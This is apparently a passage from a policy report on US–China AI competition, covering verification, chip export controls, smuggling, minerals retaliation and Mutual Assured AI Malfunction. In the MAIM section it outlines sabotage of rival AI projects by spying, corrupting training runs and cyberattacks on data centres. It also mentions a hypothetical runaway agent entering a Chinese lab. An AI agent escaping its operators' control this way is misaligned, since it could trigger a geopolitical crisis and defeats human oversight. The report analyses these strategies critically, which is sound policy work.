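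The argument about cheating is also serious, because violations may be easier to discover in the United States than in China. Suppose journalists, courts and employees would expose an American violation 80% of the time, but a Chinese one would come to light only 30% of the time. With the payoffs above, secret racing is worth 2.4 to Washington and 3.4 to Beijing, so only Beijing gains by cheating. A treaty that relied mainly on openness at home would therefore favour China, and inspectors would have to raise the chance of detection there above one half to remove the incentive to cheat. This is a reason to demand strong verification and to refuse a treaty if Beijing will not accept such checks, but it does not show that chips are impossible to count.

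### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, AI company employees added bottom-up pressure with a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the letter asked for government support for tools that would help humanity "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The article argues that such tools could let the United States and China slow down together without naively trusting each other.

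Asking governments to develop verification tools is more modest than asking them to limit AI development immediately. A government could pay for power sensors, test attacks on prototype chips and a trial at one data centre before deciding whether to sign an agreement. Barnett and Scher (2025) make a similar distinction in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, arguing that even people who reject a halt should want the ability to impose one, which they call an "off switch". They themselves want an eventual international halt, and work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards catastrophe as the likely result of present AI development.

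Employees of AI companies have some influence because the companies need their skills, and because they know what verification would have to detect. They could help test verification tools at their own companies, and some might later report violations. But only governments can agree to let inspectors into Chinese data centres, or Chinese inspectors into American ones.

Governments have made little progress toward verified limits since July. In September, when Trump showed little interest in new limits, the texts that Washington and Beijing published included no limit on training and no joint work on verification. The published accounts of the Shenzhen summit in November do not mention a training limit either. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed pairing slower development with tighter chip limits on China, which also makes it harder to present verification to Beijing as a shared project.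 Small trials would be easier to start, because an American company and a Chinese one could each install the same openly designed sensor in their own data centres and publish its error rate.

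## Chip export controls and threats of sabotage

Coercion doesn't require a rival's consent, as a verified limit does, so it appeals to officials who doubt that a rival will agree to a limit or keep its word. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the chips that train and run AI models. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a harsher approach proposed in 2025, calls for each state to threaten to disable a rival's AI project if it comes close to dominance. Defenders of each tool present it as a way to contain risk.

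### How the chip controls work

A company needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send a controlled chip to China. The requirement also covers chips made in Taiwanese factories that depend on American technology. BIS ranks chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

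| Date | American step | Chinese step |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2022** | First broad controls on AI chips and chip-making tools | |
| **October 2023** | Lower performance limits; controls on chips for Chinese companies abroad | |
| **December 2024** | Controls on more tools and companies | Ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| **April 2025** | Block on sales of Nvidia's H20; new tariffs | Controls on seven rare earths |
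| **October–November 2025** | Trade truce | Wider rare-earth controls, then suspension of these and the minerals ban |
| **January 2026** | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Limits on H200 imports |
| **November 2026** | Rule on renting chips abroad | Threat of countermeasures; minerals ban stays suspended |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a steady expansion of the controls "in fits and starts". In April 2025, for example, Washington blocked sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, then allowed them again that summer. President Biden's last major rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

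### The licensed sale of H200s

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% payment to the US government. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps exports of a chip to China at half the number shipped to American customers. It also requires an independent American laboratory to test each shipment and the buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese competitors.

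By May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. That is about six times the 145,000 in the previous section's training example. A House committee published the figures on the day of the Shenzhen summit. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips were for companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. But three of the four companies were not on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved their licences, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The fourth, Tencent, accounts for about 17%.

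Far fewer chips reached China, partly because Beijing restricted imports to encourage companies to use Chinese chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, when China still required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of H200s and related chips to China for the quarter ending on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explanation. Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders".

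How many H200s China has received is unclear. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report of about 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong. At $30,000 each, these would cost $18 billion, more than seven times the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Either Nvidia's sales figures did not yet include most of the chips, or the estimate is too high.

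### The rule on renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes. Bessent argued that it made little sense to ban a sale if the customer could lease the same computing power in a nearby country.

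Under the rule that took effect on 19 November, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or about 20 other countries, or to their subsidiaries. The limit equals about 760 H200s. At the speed assumed in the previous section, that many chips would take about 52 years to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the rule allows for small customers but not for frontier training.

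Data centres already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers an outside company that uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese customer, but exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. Separately, most advanced chips for Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries now need a licence unless the buyer is American.

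The limit applies to one data centre or to several that operate as a unit. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of 20 unconnected operators, although it would struggle to combine them for a single training run. BIS claims that large rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023. But it earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A court could therefore limit the rule.

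### Smuggling and Chinese capability

In a 2025 study for CNAS, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, almost enough for the training run in the example if one company had them all. The range is wide because the only direct evidence comes from smugglers who were caught and sellers who were willing to talk.

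Enforcement of the export controls has been slow. American officials are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, diverted chips to China. International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks* reports that Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for delaying restrictions on the company. Malaysia's trade minister has said that the country's data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These records would help catch smugglers and could later help inspectors verify an agreement.

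Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and Grace Werner think the controls have slowed China's progress towards the American frontier. But in *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), they also argue that the controls pushed Chinese researchers to use their chips more efficiently, as the developer DeepSeek did with its R1 model, and that the controls only postpone a world in which China has very powerful AI.

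The lag of about seven months since 2023 doesn't show how much the controls have achieved. Supporters can argue that China would have caught up without them, and critics that four years of tightening have not widened the gap. The November rule offers a better test because it cuts off one source of computing power on a known date. If it works, companies that rented much of their computing power should fall further behind over the next year or two than those that mostly own their chips. If they keep pace despite enforcement, the controls matter less than their supporters think.

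### Retaliation through minerals

China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to US estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024, when Washington widened its controls on chip technology, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China's rare-earth controls of April 2025 followed Trump's new tariffs, so they were not simply a response to the chip rules. Together, these measures helped push Washington into a truce that autumn.

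Beijing responded more cautiously to the November 2026 rule. Its commerce ministry accused Washington of departing from the two leaders' consensus and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, China extended the suspension of its minerals export ban, but only until 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the date roughly matches the end of the trade truce on 10 January. She said exports still need licences and China still bans sales to American military users. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that China imposed export controls on some advanced robots on 30 November.

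For now, the United States and China can each hurt the other's industry, which gives both a reason to hold back. That restraint may not last, because the United States is looking for other mineral suppliers and China is developing its own chips. Whichever succeeds first will have less to lose from a new round of controls.

### Whether a lead makes anyone safer

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made the best-known case for denying chips to China. In a 2024 essay he proposed that democracies gain "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" and then share the benefits of AI with countries that give up competing. A lead could also give the United States time to be cautious. Suppose it is eight months ahead and halves its pace while China continues at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month, so China needs 16 months to catch up. If tighter controls had first widened the lead to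 13 months, China would need 26.

But someone has to decide to use the lead for safety. Trump's former adviser David Sacks cited a lead of about the same size as a reason to hurry, and Trump has shown little interest in new limits. A lead would also give Washington more bargaining power only if it were willing to trade away some of that lead.

Paul Triolo, the consultant who wants dedicated technical staff for the incident channel, opposes the controls. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he argues that they have blocked international progress on AI safety, which he considers impossible without China, and have given Huawei and others a reason to rebuild the whole chip industry at home. He says even Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, now more or less admits that the controls sped up Chinese progress. Triolo also fears that Beijing might act against Taiwan, when it otherwise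 would not, if it thought American companies were close to decisive AI with chips from the island.

Brundage and Werner take a position between the two. They expect competition to continue, but want Washington to assure Beijing that it will not use AI to threaten Communist Party rule, and to seek commitments that both sides can verify. They warn that Beijing could build an enormous data centre much faster than the United States if it thought the party's survival was at stake.

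Those who disagree most all have a stake in the dispute. Anthropic gains if its Chinese competitors have fewer chips, Nvidia gains if they buy more, and Triolo works for a consultancy that advises companies on China.

The evidence since 2025 weakens the strongest claims on both sides. Beijing restricted H200 imports even after Washington allowed the sales, so relaxing the controls now would probably not stop China from building its own chips. China's policy of self-sufficiency in chips began well before the 2022 controls, though they may have sped it up. Bessent still thinks China is "many years behind" in chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *Scott Bessent Says Trump-Xi Talks Did Not Address Jensen Huang*.

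Triolo's claim that controls preclude safety cooperation is also too strong. Export controls took over the Geneva talks in 2024, but the two governments agreed on the Lima statement and the incident channel while the controls were in force, and Xi received Trump warmly three days after Washington announced the latest rule. Triolo's argument would gain support if Beijing suspended the incident channel over chips, as would Amodei's if Washington offered to slow development because its lead was secure.

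### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They reason that a state with vastly superior AI could disarm or dominate the others, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore rather sabotage the project than wait. If every state expects this, none gains by bidding for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already in this position because AI projects are so easy to attack.

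A state would first spy on the project, then secretly damage it, perhaps by having an employee corrupt a training run. It could go on to launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the building. In the racing game described at the start, inspectors and a penalty could make racing unattractive. Under MAIM, spies serve as the inspectors and sabotage is the penalty, so no treaty is needed.

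The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could still destroy the other after being attacked. But the comparison is weak in one important respect. A state that waits too long to sabotage an AI project may lose the ability to stop it, so states have a reason to act early under MAIM.

To judge when sabotage is justified, a state has to know how capable a rival's models are, which satellites cannot show. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a state could miss a breakthrough in algorithms or mistake ordinary progress for one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that AI companies are large and poorly protected, so foreign spies can learn a lot about them. That is plausible today, but a company that expects sabotage will tighten its security,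 and its rivals will then learn less about its models.

The most obvious trigger for sabotage is a project in which AI systems carry out AI research with little human help, because progress could then become too fast for rivals to follow. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), object that AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without a precise threshold. Unclear thresholds did not prevent deterrence in the Cold War, but a state that is unsure whether a rival has crossed one may still attack.

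Suppose a government is considering an attack on a rival's AI project. It values preventing the rival's dominance at 100, gives the attack a 50% chance of success, and puts the expected harm from retaliation at 10. If *p* is the probability that the project would bring dominance, the expected value of attacking is 50*p* − 10, which is positive when *p* exceeds 20%. Even if the government estimates *p* correctly, about four out of five attacks made just above that threshold would hit projects that would not have brought dominance.

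**Ability to stop a project.** If attackers have a 90% chance of disabling any one site, they have only a 35% chance of disabling all ten sites in the dispersed project described earlier (0.9^10). Developers can also keep copies of a partly trained model elsewhere and resume training on other chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to move to stronger measures if a first attempt fails, but each step makes war more likely.

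Sabotage has a mixed record against nuclear programmes. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later enriched far more uranium. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein began a larger, secret weapons programme. The attacks delayed both programmes but did not persuade either government to stop. MAIM would work best when a short delay to a project was enough, for example while governments negotiated.

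To keep retaliation limited, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and explain in advance how they would escalate. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation question the analogy with nuclear deterrence, partly because MAIM relies on striking first. A government whose data centre has been destroyed may not accept that the attack was limited, whatever the attacker announced beforehand.

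Triolo warns that uncertainty about who is ahead could lead to pre-emptive attacks on data centres. He considers such attacks the main danger, although MAIM depends on them for stability. A runaway agent that entered a Chinese AI laboratory would increase that danger, because Beijing could mistake it for the start of American sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply more broadly that the alternatives are worse, because states will be tempted to sabotage a threatening project whether or not anyone calls sabotage a strategy. They have a point about the temptation. It is a good reason to discuss which attacks would be most dangerous and to agree not to attack any data centre that supports nuclear warning, but a weaker reason to make sabotage the main protection against a race.

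### Russia

The United States and its allies have restricted chip exports to Russia since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The November rule also covers Russian companies that rent large amounts of computing power abroad, and exporters who want an H200 licence must list any remote users in Russia. These measures make it harder for Russia to train a frontier model, but they have not kept AI out of its weapons. The V2U drone, for example, uses a small Nvidia computer, which is much easier to smuggle than a rack of servers.

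Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is less mutual when it involves Russia, because Russia has no frontier AI project that others could disable. Moscow could sabotage an American data centre without risking one of comparable value, and Russian military hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. To deter such an attack, Washington would have to take the dispute beyond AI by threatening sanctions, a cyberattack on another target, military force or something similar.

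An American attack on a Russian computer network could be even more dangerous. Russia's doctrine allows for nuclear use if an enemy's action against critical government or military sites would disrupt its nuclear response. An American planner might target a data centre for its AI work without knowing that it also processes missile warnings. Russia could also threaten nuclear retaliation if it thought a foreign AI project would soon help an adversary find its submarines and mobile launchers. Other governments could not safely test whether that threat was a bluff.

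### Coercion without agreement

Chip controls and MAIM are both top-down and leave officials to settle details such as how many chips count as "significant" computing power. Unlike the Lima statement, they can start without the rival's agreement. Washington can refuse an export licence without trusting Beijing, for example. But Beijing has accepted no obligation, and it can respond by restricting mineral exports, smuggling chips or making its own.

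Chip export controls mainly limit what a rival can do. They may delay an AI system that threatens nuclear forces, which would reduce one cause of crisis, but they do nothing about a drone collision or a false missile warning. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on the threat of sabotage, is meant to prevent a dangerous race, but if the threat fails to deter a rival, carrying it out is itself an escalation.

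To change a rival's behaviour, a threat must also come with a credible promise that compliance will end the pressure. MAIM offers such a promise in principle, since a state that does not make a bid for dominance can keep its data centres. Washington has not said what change in Chinese behaviour would end the chip controls, so Beijing has little reason to offer concessions.
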